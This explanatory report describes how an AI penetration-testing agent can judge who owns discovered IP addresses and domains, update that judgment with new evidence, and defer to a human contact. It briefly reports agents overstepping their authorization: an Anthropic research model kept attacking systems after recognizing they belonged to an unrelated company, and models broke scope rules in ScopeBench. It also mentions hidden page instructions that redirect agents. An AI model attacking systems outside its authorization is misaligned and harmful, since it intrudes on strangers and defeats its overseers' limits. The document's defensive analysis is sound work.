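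An agent looking up who owns a domain name needs tools that support the replacement for WHOIS, the older lookup service. According to a post on the NANOG mailing list (2026), a forum for network operators, the body that oversees domain names stopped requiring WHOIS in January 2025, and many domain registries have since turned off their WHOIS servers. An agent that gets no answer from one of these servers might wrongly conclude that nobody owns the name.

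The registries may list several organizations for one address. *Prefix2Org* (Gouda, Dainotti and Testart, 2025) presents a dataset that sorts these organizations into direct owners and delegated customers. A direct owner received its address block from a registry and can choose which company connects it to the internet. A delegated customer received its block from another organization and must return it when the contract ends. The dataset assigns each of the registries' 22 labels for these arrangements to one of the two groups.

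For example, Verizon Business is the direct owner of a large block that contains 63.80.52.0/24. The records list two delegated customers for that smaller range, Bandwidth.com and Ceva. An agent that looked only at the direct owner would attribute Ceva's addresses to Verizon. For 31.7% of IPv4 blocks, the direct owner and the delegated customer are different organizations. Alder, which gets its range from an internet provider, would be a delegated customer.

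Prefix2Org, a dataset that matches IP address blocks to organizations, covers 99.96% of the IPv4 blocks visible on the public internet in September 2024. The researchers checked it against lists covering 9.3% of the addresses in use on the public internet, mostly large companies' published lists of their own ranges. It attributed 99% of the listed blocks to the right organization.

This figure is the dataset's recall, the share of an organization's known blocks that it found. But an agent starts with an address and needs to know how often the name attached to it is wrong. Gouda and colleagues could measure this only for Cloudflare and a large Japanese internet provider, which had supplied complete lists, and they report no false positives for either. Most published lists leave out ranges that a company uses internally, so a correct match can look like a mistake.

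There is less evidence about small organizations. Recall was 99.8% for 775 institutions affiliated with an American academic network, most of them small. The researchers also emailed 82 small organizations around the world, and the five that replied all confirmed the results.

Even a perfect version of this dataset might not show whose system asset B is. It maps whole blocks, so it would attribute all 256 of Alder's addresses to the same organization. If the internet provider had reassigned one of them to another customer, the dataset probably wouldn't show the change.

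### Leased addresses and neglected records

Some companies lease out IP addresses without providing an internet connection. The lease gives the customer no permanent registration rights, according to ARIN (2023), the North American registry. Gouda and colleagues write that the records for a leased block may list the customer, the leasing company, or only "Private Customer". If the original holder keeps full control of the block, the records may list neither the leasing company nor the customer.

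In *Sublet Your Subnet*, Du, Fontugne and colleagues (2024) looked for leased IP address blocks by comparing each block's registered holder with the network that carried its traffic. They generally inferred a lease if the two had no known business relationship. They classified 47,318 blocks as leased in April 2024, or 4.1% of those on the public internet. In a check against known cases, 98% of the blocks they classified as leased were correct, but they missed 18% of actual leases.

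In one example, GCI Network holds a block of addresses, the leasing platform IPXO maintains the entry for a smaller range inside it, and an unrelated network carries the traffic. The customer using the addresses could be a fourth party, since some cloud providers carry traffic for addresses that their customers lease elsewhere. An agent that asked any of the first three for permission might be asking a company with no control over the machine.

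A mismatch between an address block's registered and actual locations is weak evidence that the block is leased. For one group of blocks with such mismatches, *WHEREIS* (2026) found that the share also appearing as leased in Du and colleagues' data ranged from zero in Latin America to 42.9% in Africa. If asset B seems to be in another country, the agent has a reason to investigate but can't assume that the address is leased.

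Many records are also old. About 30% of the IPv4 space in use was assigned before the regional registries existed, and ARIN's *Data Accuracy* says that nearly half of ARIN's networks from that period have no validated contact. The holder's name may still be correct, but nobody has recently confirmed the contact. *Your Number Resource Record Is a Part of the Internet's Infrastructure* (Liedel, 2026) attributes this to the myth that updating a record changes the holder's rights or requires a new agreement with ARIN.

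Neglected records also attract criminals, who look for dormant entries and check whether a working organization still uses the addresses, according to ARIN's *The Importance of Data Accuracy*. A recent update to a record is therefore reassuring only if the real holder made it.

### Routing announcements

Network operators announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. These announcements are usually current, because traffic would otherwise fail to arrive. But they identify the company that carries the traffic, and that company may not hold the addresses. Gouda and colleagues found 16,801 organizations, about 21% of those in their data, that held addresses but had no network number of their own, so another company had to announce the addresses for them.

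Announcements can also be false. *Back-to-the-Future Whois* (2022) notes that organizations regularly announce blocks they aren't supposed to. The paper describes a service for finding out who announced an address on a past date, which could help the agent check whether Alder's range had moved to another network since the hospital signed the scope. However, operators have agreed not to announce blocks smaller than 256 addresses, the size of Alder's whole range, so the public announcement could stay the same if the internet provider gave a single address in the range to another customer.

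Address holders can use a system called RPKI to sign statements about which network may announce their blocks. This makes false announcements easier to detect, but *The 'I' in RPKI Does Not Stand for Identity* (Bush and Housley, 2022) explains that the signature doesn't identify the holder. It proves only that the signer is authorized to make statements about those addresses.

### DNS records and certificates

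A domain's owner can point a name at any address without asking whoever uses that address. If `larch.example` points to asset B, a company called Larch may run the machine, or Larch may have forgotten to update its records. A reverse DNS record maps an address to a name, and whoever manages the address can enter any name. The evidence is stronger when the two records match, because someone who controls only the domain usually can't set the reverse record.

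An agent can read a website's certificate by connecting as a browser does. Public issuers make applicants show that they control the domain name, so a certificate is better evidence of who controls the name than of who controls the address. Someone else can copy the certificate but can't use it to complete an encrypted connection without its private key. A self-signed certificate is much weaker evidence because the machine's operator can put any name in it. New equipment often comes with one that names the manufacturer.

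Certificates can also stay in use after their information is out of date. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* reports that researchers found servers still using more than 192,000 certificates months after the domains had expired. Servers were using another 7,300 after someone new had registered the domain. In those cases, the certificate could lead an agent to the domain's new owner while the previous owner still ran the machine.

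### Pages, accounts and the client's own records

The name or logo on a page can help an agent decide whom to ask. AquaLab's *Borges*, a program that groups networks by parent company, uses AI to analyze registry records, websites and the small icons that browsers display in tabs. It has a reported accuracy of 0.947 in identifying networks with the same parent. Those companies presumably weren't trying to mislead anyone, but a page that an agent finds during a test may be a copy or a trap.

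An accurate name can still be ambiguous. Fastly, Inc. is an international content-delivery company, and Fastly Network Solution is an unrelated hosting company in Vietnam. Gouda and colleagues told them apart by checking which networks announced their IP addresses and which RPKI certificates covered those addresses.

Researchers sometimes have only website content as evidence. *Uncovering IP Address Hosting Types Behind Malicious Websites* (2021) studied 200,000 hosting addresses to find out which served a single customer. The researchers could get registration records for only some of the domains, and most of those records hid the owner's name, so they also compared the websites. They assumed that an address served one customer if all its sites had similar content.

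Cloud account and tenant identifiers are harder to fake because the provider assigns them. But an agent often can't read a machine's account identifier from outside. The Anthropic research model that recognized an unrelated company's cloud account had already broken into the machine. Alder's agent should instead ask the hospital for its account numbers and a current list of the resources in each account. The list shows which systems are in those accounts, though a contractor may run other systems for the hospital from its own account.

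The reliability of an asset inventory depends on how the client maintains it. A list generated from a cloud account this morning is better evidence than a spreadsheet from last year. Even a company's official list may include systems that belong to someone else. For example, Amazon's published IP address ranges include 121 blocks that belong to its cloud service partners in China.

The authorizing contact can answer all three questions, but may be wrong about the first two. The agent can ask how the contact knows. If the contact has only checked the scope document, the answer adds little. It would be much better for one of Alder's technicians to log in to the machine and add an agreed word to its login page. If the word appears, Alder can at least change that page, which would be hard to explain if the machine belonged to a bakery.

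### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose the agent checks three lookup websites and all of them list asset B as Alder's. If each site copied the name from the registry, the agent should count only the registry record as evidence.

*ASINT* (2025), a study of how to match networks to organizations, notes that earlier datasets draw on the same two sources, WHOIS and PeeringDB. PeeringDB, a directory that network operators fill in themselves, covers only about 29% of networks. Two of these datasets can therefore agree because both used the same outdated WHOIS entry.

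AI models can also share a mistake. In *Airavat* (2026), four models wrote 12 programs to do the same job as Prefix2Org. All 12 ran successfully, but none produced a correct mapping. Each program failed to remove an entry that covers every address on the internet, so it matched every block to a catch-all record. An agent that asked several copies of itself who owned asset B could likewise get the same wrong answer from all of them.

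A separate check based on published research corrected the error. The question put to the models also had to be clearer. A corrected program labeled 60–65% of cases correctly without an explanation of "direct owner" and "delegated customer". With hints about what the terms meant, it got 20 of 22 labels right.

Different kinds of evidence can also come from the same source. SC Media's *Old WHOIS domain could have issued countless fraudulent TLS/SSL certificates* reports that security researchers paid $20 for an expired domain that had hosted the WHOIS server for .mobi names. Within days, more than 135,000 systems sent it about 2.5 million queries. Some certificate issuers used WHOIS to find out whom to contact about a domain, so an attacker could have used false replies to obtain certificates. The certificate would then have agreed with the WHOIS record even though both were false.

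A stale DNS record can have the same effect. If an old Alder name still points to an address that someone else now rents, that person may be able to pass a certificate issuer's check and get a genuine certificate for the name. The certificate would seem to confirm the DNS record, even though the issuer relied on that record to grant it.

The agent should also give less weight to anything an outsider can write. Evidence helps only when it would probably be different if the machine belonged to someone else. Anyone can put Alder's logo on a page, including someone who wants the hospital's agent to attack a rival. The provider's list of Alder's resources deserves more weight because an outsider would have to break into the account or deceive the provider to change it.

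### Asset B in odds

The agent can combine several pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that asset B is still Alder's, which are the probability that it is divided by the probability that it isn't. For each piece of evidence, it then multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if Alder's ÷ probability if reassigned)

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, the agent gives a 0.95 probability that the address is still Alder's, so the odds are 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. It then finds a certificate that names Larch, sees that the registry still lists Alder, and learns that the address is missing from Alder's current cloud inventory. (Assume that Alder's internet provider also sells it cloud services, so the inventory should include the address.)

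| Evidence | Probability if Alder's | Probability if reassigned | Ratio | New odds | Probability it is Alder's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 19 | 0.950 |
| Certificate names another company | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.633 | 0.388 |
| Registry still names Alder | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.357 | 0.860 | 0.462 |
| Cloud inventory omits the address | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

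The certificate and the inventory have large effects because each would be surprising if the address were still Alder's. The registry record matters much less, since an outdated record would often name Alder too. If the agent checked three copies of that record and counted each one separately, the probability after the certificate would be 0.613 instead of 0.462. The agent would then think asset B was probably Alder's because it had repeated a lookup.

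The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the agent began at 0.99, the same evidence would lower the probability to 0.186. A testing company could improve on these invented numbers by recording how often listed addresses in its past engagements turned out to belong to someone else.

The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the agent knows whether the address is Alder's. This means that among addresses that are still Alder's, those with another company's certificate must be no more likely than the rest to be missing from the inventory, and the same must be true among reassigned addresses.

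This assumption could easily be wrong. Larch might be a contractor that runs the machine for Alder from its own cloud account, which would explain both the certificate and the gap in the inventory. Suppose the chance of a gap is 0.60 instead of 0.05 among Alder's addresses with another company's certificate. The last ratio becomes 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.612, and the final probability is 0.345 instead of 0.042. Asking Alder whether it has a contract with Larch would help the agent more than another registry lookup.

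### Ownership is not permission

If the evidence had instead left the agent 99% sure that asset B was Alder's, that might have met the agent's threshold for ownership. But it wouldn't mean that Alder had agreed to this test, as with the infusion pumps in the earlier hospital example.

Finding the right organization doesn't settle who can give permission on its behalf either. Bush and Housley point out that the person who manages a company's IP addresses is unlikely to have the authority to let anyone into its servers. Even if the registry contact agreed to the agent's request, the agent would still have to ask Alder's authorizing contact.

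## How should an agent revise its scope decisions as it learns more?

As Alder's agent gathered evidence about asset B, the machine with the unfamiliar login page, the probability that the hospital still held the address fell from 0.950 to 0.042. An agent that made up its mind at the start and never reconsidered would probably have attacked a stranger. The following procedure combines the stop-and-ask practice of human testers with recent research on when AI agents should ask for help:

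1. Record each newly found asset as undetermined and don't attack it.
2. Compare the asset with the scope text. If the text excludes it or doesn't cover it, leave it alone, and ask the authorizing contact for an amendment if a test seems worthwhile.
3. If the text covers the asset, look for evidence of what it is and who controls it, without breaking in. Then attack it, ask the contact or leave it alone, depending on the evidence.
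4. Check the verdict again immediately before connecting.
5. Return the asset to undetermined whenever something happens that could have made the verdict wrong.
6. If the verdict was wrong, stop, find the later decisions that relied on it, protect any data and report.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently never the whole.

### Why every asset starts as undetermined

The agent attacks neither undetermined assets nor out-of-scope ones, but it keeps looking for evidence about whether the undetermined ones are in scope. If it marked every new asset as out of scope, it would have no reason to look further and might never test a forgotten hospital server. If it instead assumed they were all in scope, it would attack first and look for evidence of permission later, if at all.

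The agent should read the scope text first because the text alone often settles the matter. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, sorts the reasons for holding back by how much an agent has to know to notice them. Some are visible in the instructions, some in the descriptions of the agent's tools, and some only in the results the tools return. The reason for holding back on Asset C, the service provider's console, is visible in the instructions because the console is on neither of Alder's lists. For Asset B, the reason is visible only in tool results, since nothing in the scope text suggests that the address now belongs to someone else.

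The agent should save each scope decision with the evidence for it, the time, and the network from which the agent reached the system. It needs to record the network because different systems can have the same private address on different networks. It needs the evidence and the time in case the decision turns out to be wrong.

### Attacking, asking or leaving alone

Suppose the scope text covers an asset, and the agent gives a probability *p* that the asset still belongs to Alder. A successful test of an Alder machine is worth 1. An attack on someone else's machine does harm of 200. A question costs 0.1 for the contact's time, and leaving the asset alone is worth nothing. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. The expected values are:

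- attack: *p* − 200(1 − *p*)
- ask, then attack only if the answer is yes: *p* − 0.1
- leave alone: 0

Asking is better than leaving the asset alone when *p* − 0.1 > 0, so *p* > 0.10. Attacking at once is better than asking when *p* − 200(1 − *p*) > *p* − 0.1, which simplifies to 200(1 − *p*) < 0.1, so *p* > 0.9995. The agent should therefore ask whenever the probability is between 0.10 and 0.9995. For a benefit *b*, a harm *h* and a penalty *c* for asking, the bounds are *c*/*b* and 1 − *c*/*h*.

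After seeing the certificate and the registry record, the agent put the probability that asset B was in scope at 0.462. Asking was then worth 0.362, and attacking about −107. When the agent learned that Alder's inventory omitted the address, the probability fell to 0.042 and the value of asking to −0.058, so it should leave the machine alone. But if Larch, the company on the certificate, might be Alder's contractor, the probability would fall only to 0.345, and the agent should still ask.

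The table shows how other costs would change the decision.

| Benefit | Harm | Cost of asking | Ask between | Asset B at 0.462 | Asset B at 0.042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.9995 | Ask | Leave alone |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.995 | Ask | Leave alone |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.99995 | Ask | Leave alone |
| 1 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99995 | Ask | Ask |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.9975 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
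| 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.9995 | Ask | Ask |

The agent doesn't attack asset B in any of these cases. With a 0.462 probability that B is Alder's, a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it would attack only if the harm to a stranger were below 0.19. The benefit doesn't affect the upper bound, because an agent that asks about one of Alder's machines still gets to test it, so a target's value is no reason to skip the question.

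The calculation is a simple case of a standard rule. *Value of Information* (2026) has an agent estimate how much each possible question would improve its decision, and ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. In its experiments, mistakes did little harm because a user could correct an action that wasn't what they wanted, but a later correction can't undo an intrusion.

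The bounds also assume that the authorizing contact is always right. Suppose the contact correctly says yes for every address that Alder holds, but also says yes for 2% of reassigned ones. A yes would then raise the probability that Alder holds asset B from 0.462 to 0.977. If the agent has no further question to ask, attacking is better than leaving the asset alone only when that probability is above 200/201, or about 0.995, so the agent should still not attack. A yes would be enough only if the contact made this mistake for fewer than about 0.4% of reassigned addresses. A technician's agreed change to the login page would therefore be much better evidence than the contact's word.

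### Only the contact can add an asset

The agent can't use this calculation to add an asset that the scope text doesn't cover. The benefit of 1 depends on Alder having permitted the test, and Alder hasn't permitted tests of unlisted assets, even if the agent is certain who owns them. The agent can only ask for an amendment or leave the server alone. With the same values as before, it should ask if the chance that the contact will agree and has the authority to do so is above 0.10.

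Asking can be worthwhile even when the agent has no doubt about ownership, because the answer could be an amendment that changes what the agent is authorized to do. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no information value if it leaves the agent's beliefs, its authorization and the value of its later actions unchanged. A tenth registry lookup on a server that everyone agrees is Alder's has no information value by this test.

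An agent can narrow its scope on new evidence without anyone's approval. If it learns that a listed address now belongs to Larch, it can stop treating the address as in scope, because it has no duty to attack everything on the list. If it later decides the address is in scope after all, it should get the contact's agreement before returning to it. In replays, Anthropic's research model usually kept attacking after recognizing a real company, which shows how easily an agent can find a reason to continue.

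This asymmetry also protects against hostile pages. BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that instructions hidden in a web page can change what an agent does, whereas nobody can reprogram a human tester that way. If only the contact can widen the scope, a page's claim to be in scope has no effect. A page can still make the agent stop, for instance with a false notice that another company owns the machine. *ATOBench* tells its agents to treat everything the target supplies as untrusted evidence and not to stop merely because a page claims to be secure. A claim about ownership deserves more caution, because ignoring a true one could lead the agent to attack a stranger's system. The agent can pause and ask the contact about it.

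Software outside the model should enforce the limit, because models often broke clear rules in ScopeBench. In the design by David and colleagues, a monitor checks each action before it happens against the permitted targets, permitted and forbidden kinds of action, budgets and disclosure rules. They prove that the monitor blocks every action outside the written rules, provided that every action passes through it. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the rules, and their formal model leaves out time limits, which the procedure needs for verdicts that expire.

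The security company Aikido sells an AI pentesting service that enforces scope at the network level. In *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design*, the company's own account of its product, Shah writes that the network blocks any domain the customer hasn't listed and that redirects to out-of-scope domains fail. In one case Shah describes, an agent followed an application's behavior toward the customer's production systems, and the network blocked the request. Aikido also lets agents reach some systems, such as a login portal, but instructs them not to attack those systems, so that boundary still depends on the agent following the instruction.

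Blocking unlisted targets would not protect asset B, because its address is on the list. The enforcement software should therefore also block any listed asset that the agent currently marks as undetermined or out of scope.

### Events that reopen a verdict

| Event | What may have changed | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A name leads to a new address | Another organization may run the machine there | Give the machine at the new address its own verdict |
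| A server sends a redirect | The destination may belong to anyone | Decide on the destination before following |
| The agent finds a password or token | It may open a system outside the scope | Identify that system from the scope and the client's records before using the credential |
| A new network route appears | A familiar private address may lead to a different machine | Record the address together with the network |
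| Signs of another tenant appear | The agent may have crossed into another customer's portion | Stop and work out where the boundary is |
| New evidence contradicts the verdict | The agent may have misidentified the system | Return the asset to undetermined |
| The verdict reaches its expiry time | The address or domain may have changed hands | Repeat the lookups |

Software can detect most events that should reopen a scope verdict and reopen it automatically. Contradictory evidence is harder to handle because the agent has to recognize the contradiction. Fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognized real systems that the original had explained away, so an agent could periodically ask a fresh copy to judge the evidence for each verdict.

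The agent can estimate how long a verdict should last from how often identifiers are reassigned. Suppose 5% of the addresses on scope lists like Alder's pass to someone else each year, at a steady rate. If the agent is certain of a verdict on Monday, the probability that it still holds after *t* days is 0.95^(*t*/365). This drops below 0.9995 after about three and a half days, so a two-week test would need several rounds of checks. Addresses in a public cloud can pass to another customer within a day and would need checks much more often.

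### Checking immediately before connecting

A verdict can also become wrong in the moments between the check and the attack. Suppose the agent looks up `records.alder.example`, confirms that the address is in Alder's range, and passes the name to a testing tool. The tool looks up the name again, gets a different address, and attacks that one. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The tool can avoid it here by connecting to the address the agent just checked.

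*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) used 66 tasks to study this problem in AI agents. Three measures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%: rewriting the agents' prompts, monitoring whether information had changed since the agent checked it, and combining tools so that less could happen between a check and its use. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), placed only two papers in this category. The other paper found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change after the agent has decided what to do on it.

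Both studies give good reason to put the last check in the program that makes the connection rather than rely on the agent to remember it, though neither concerned penetration tests. The program can instantly check the address, the exclusions, the expiry time and any message from the contact. It can't investigate ownership that quickly, so it must use the saved verdict and refuse to connect if the verdict has expired.

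### When a verdict turns out to be wrong

Suppose the agent marked asset B as in scope on Monday, broke in, and found a password in a file. On Tuesday it used the password to log in to a hospital server. On Wednesday it learns that Larch, which has no connection with Alder, has held asset B's address for a month.

The agent should immediately stop everything it is doing on Larch's machine. It shouldn't log back in to remove its traces, since that would be another intrusion and could destroy evidence that Larch needs. If it left a program running there, Larch has to know at once so that its own staff can remove it.

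The agent then has to trace every later decision that relied on the wrong verdict. The hospital server is still in scope if its address is on the list and Alder's inventory confirms it. But the agent got in with Larch's password, so it has to end that session and can't use the password again. If the agent had identified a third machine as Alder's because the machine resembled asset B, that machine's status goes back to undetermined. Without a record of the reasons for each verdict, the agent would have to reopen every decision since Monday.

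Larch's data needs protection from Alder as well as from outsiders. The agent should stop reading the files, restrict access to any copies and keep their contents out of the hospital's report. Microsoft's and Meta's rules require testers to delete data they reached by accident, but Larch may need to know exactly what the agent took. The agent can list the files and keep the copies locked until the people responsible decide when to delete them. XBOW advises clients to decide before a test starts how to preserve evidence and who is accountable.

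The agent should report all this to the authorizing contact and the testing company, including the times, addresses, actions and data involved. One of them, rather than the agent, should then tell Larch, because an unexpected message from an AI agent might look like an extortion attempt.

### Too many questions, slow answers

With a lower bound of 0.10 and an upper bound of 0.9995, the agent would have to ask about nearly everything. At the starting probability of 0.95, it would have to ask about all 256 addresses in Alder's range.

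Most addresses don't need a separate question, because the agent can ask for the hospital's current inventory once, before the test. With the same invented probabilities as before, finding an address in the inventory multiplies the odds that it is Alder's by 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5. The odds rise from 19 to 902.5, and the probability rises to 0.9989. Another independent piece of evidence, such as a certificate for an authorized name, would bring the probability above 0.9995 if that evidence were a little over twice as likely on an Alder machine as on a stranger's.

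Grouping assets into one question lowers the penalty for asking about each. If a question with a penalty of 0.1 covers ten assets, the penalty is 0.01 per asset, and the table shows that the agent should then ask about asset B even at 0.042. But the contact needs to answer for each asset separately. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) warn in *ScopeJudge* that people who receive many permission requests start approving them without understanding them. For asset B, even a 2% rate of mistaken approvals was too high.

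An agent can also search for an answer itself, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for this. If the records contain the answer with probability *r*, and each search finds an answer that is there with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

*rα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

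With *r* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21%, 14% and 8% on the next three. After a few failed searches, the agent would do better to ask.

Slow answers matter less if the agent has other work. In the model by Wang and colleagues, several agents share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent can benefit from asking earlier if it has work that doesn't depend on the answer, since the person may reply while it works. It can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Alder's agent could ask about asset B on the first morning and test the patient portal while it waits. Only an amendment can settle whether an unlisted asset is in scope, so finding out who owns it wouldn't be enough to withdraw the question.

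The order in which the person answers matters too. Wang and colleagues show that no rule that ranks each task on its own is always best, because a reply to one agent delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delay, searching and the person's time by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and includes no penalty for attacking a stranger's system, so an agent could use it to schedule questions but not to decide when to attack.

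A slow reply can still reduce the value of a test. If half the benefit disappears while the agent waits, asking is worth 0.5*p* − 0.1, so the lower bound rises to 0.20 and the upper bound falls to about 0.997. Asset B, at 0.462, is still well within that range.

### Lost coverage and missing contacts

An agent that leaves doubtful assets alone will miss some flaws in Alder's own systems. Under the invented costs, skipping 200 of Alder's machines loses as much as attacking one stranger. But finding the flaws in a forgotten server that criminals could use to reach patient records might be worth far more than the 1 assumed in that comparison, which is a reason to ask about such a server sooner. The agent should also list every asset it skipped, with the reason, so that Alder doesn't mistake an untested machine for a safe one.

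Alder can reduce the number of doubtful assets by agreeing on ownership rules beforehand. For example, any machine in the hospital's current cloud inventory could be in scope if it has a certificate for an authorized name and isn't a medical device. The agent could then treat a new machine that met the rule as in scope without asking again, because the contact had already approved the rule. The medical device exception would protect infusion pumps only if the agent could recognize them. No such rule could cover the service provider's console or the laboratory, since Alder can't give permission for either.

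CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which US agencies can adapt for outside researchers, shows how precise such rules can be. Its example excludes a family of subdomains except for one named group within it. The template also excludes every service the policy doesn't list, including connected services, and tells researchers to ask before they start if they are unsure. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of get.gov, where US public bodies register their domains, also invites researchers to suggest unlisted systems that deserve a test, as long as they discuss it before testing.

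If nobody can answer, attacking a system scores better than leaving it alone in the calculation once the probability that it is Alder's exceeds 0.995. This is troubling because the agent would attack on weaker evidence than when it had someone to consult. The risk also accumulates with each attack. If the agent attacked 256 addresses, each with an independent 0.997 probability of being Alder's, it would have a 54% chance of hitting at least one that belonged to someone else (1 − 0.997^256). If each probability were 0.9995, the chance would be 12%.

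An agent without a contact should therefore keep the stricter bound of 0.9995 and leave alone any system that falls below it. This could make the test useless if most of the client's assets are doubtful, but then the client should appoint a contact before the test begins. A client with nobody free to answer questions would also struggle to deal with an intrusion into the wrong company.

### Authorization that a session can only narrow

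A rule against widening the scope during a test works only if the software enforces it. Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes putting the client's permission in a digitally signed file. The file names the client, the operator, the permitted targets, the most intrusive action allowed and the dates. Before each action, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) checks the signature, the dates and the target. Local settings can remove targets during a session, but nothing the agent does can add one.

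Dos Santos tested the idea in six cases, without an AI model, on the September 18, 2026 version of NeuroSploit, an open-source testing program. NeuroSploit accepted a valid file and refused one that had been altered and one signed with the wrong key. It flagged an expired file, although the expected result was a refusal. It also dropped a machine that appeared in the local settings but not in the signed file.

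In the last case, the main target was outside the authorized scope. NeuroSploit should have refused to start, but it scanned the target and recorded the start of the engagement as "allow". This is a serious gap, because a mistake about the main target can direct the whole test at a stranger's systems. Dos Santos reports the failure, rates the program as only partly meeting the requirement, and says the first fix should be to check the main target at the start.

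The paper also lists tests that nobody had yet run, including tests of redirects, DNS answers that change during a session, aliases to outside companies and newly discovered subdomains. There is therefore no evidence yet that the program handles these events correctly, and they are the ones most likely to make a verdict wrong.

The signature currently uses a secret key that both sides share, so the operator could sign a permission that the client never gave. The paper recommends using a private key that only the client holds, but even then a valid file could include asset B.

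NeuroSploit also keeps a log that could help an agent trace the effects of a wrong verdict. Each entry contains a code computed partly from the previous entry, so altering or removing an entry breaks the chain of codes. The program's tests detected such changes. Someone able to rewrite the entire log could still compute a new chain. The proposed defense is to store some of the codes elsewhere, but it has only been designed, not built.

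Dos Santos develops NeuroSploit and discloses this as a competing interest. The paper reports no outside funding.

### Scores that send doubtful assets to a person

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, also by Dos Santos, who has the same interest in NeuroSploit, proposes referring the doubtful host `internal-staging.example.com` to a person. A small model that outputs only probabilities would produce the scores.

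The paper describes this use but doesn't test it, and lists scope checks among its future work. Its experiment tested how NeuroSploit finds and grades flaws. The program ran once with the small model and once without it against one practice website with 13 planted flaws, and found nine with the model and ten without. These results don't show whether the model helps with scope decisions, and with only one run of each kind, they are weak evidence even about flaws.

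A score is useful for this purpose only if it is calibrated, meaning that assets with a score of 0.8 are in scope about 80% of the time. The paper reports an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.246 for Jev, a commercial model, and 0.081 for Laya, an open-source one. The figures come from different tasks, none about scope. The agent may attack without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.0005, and Laya's gap is 162 times that. Neither model could safely approve an attack unless it did far better on scope decisions than on the tasks its developers tested.

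The cutoffs would also need to be much stricter than those for reported flaws. The paper suggests automatically accepting a reported flaw if its score is above 0.85. Under the costs used for asset B, attacking an asset with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.85 would have an expected value of 0.85 − 30 = −29.15. Even an asset with a score of 0.98 should be referred to a person.

The paper also argues that the check would be consistent, because the same asset and scope text always produce the same score. But the model would also repeat its mistakes, and the scope text doesn't show whether an address has a new owner. The paper warns that text from a hostile target could shift the scores used to judge flaws, and a scope check that read the target's pages would have the same problem.

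Such a model could still help if it were allowed only to narrow the scope. The agent could ask the contact about a listed asset with a low score, but a high score would give it no new permission. NeuroSploit already limits its small model in a similar way. The model can lower confidence in a reported flaw but can't restore one that the program's fixed checks have rejected.
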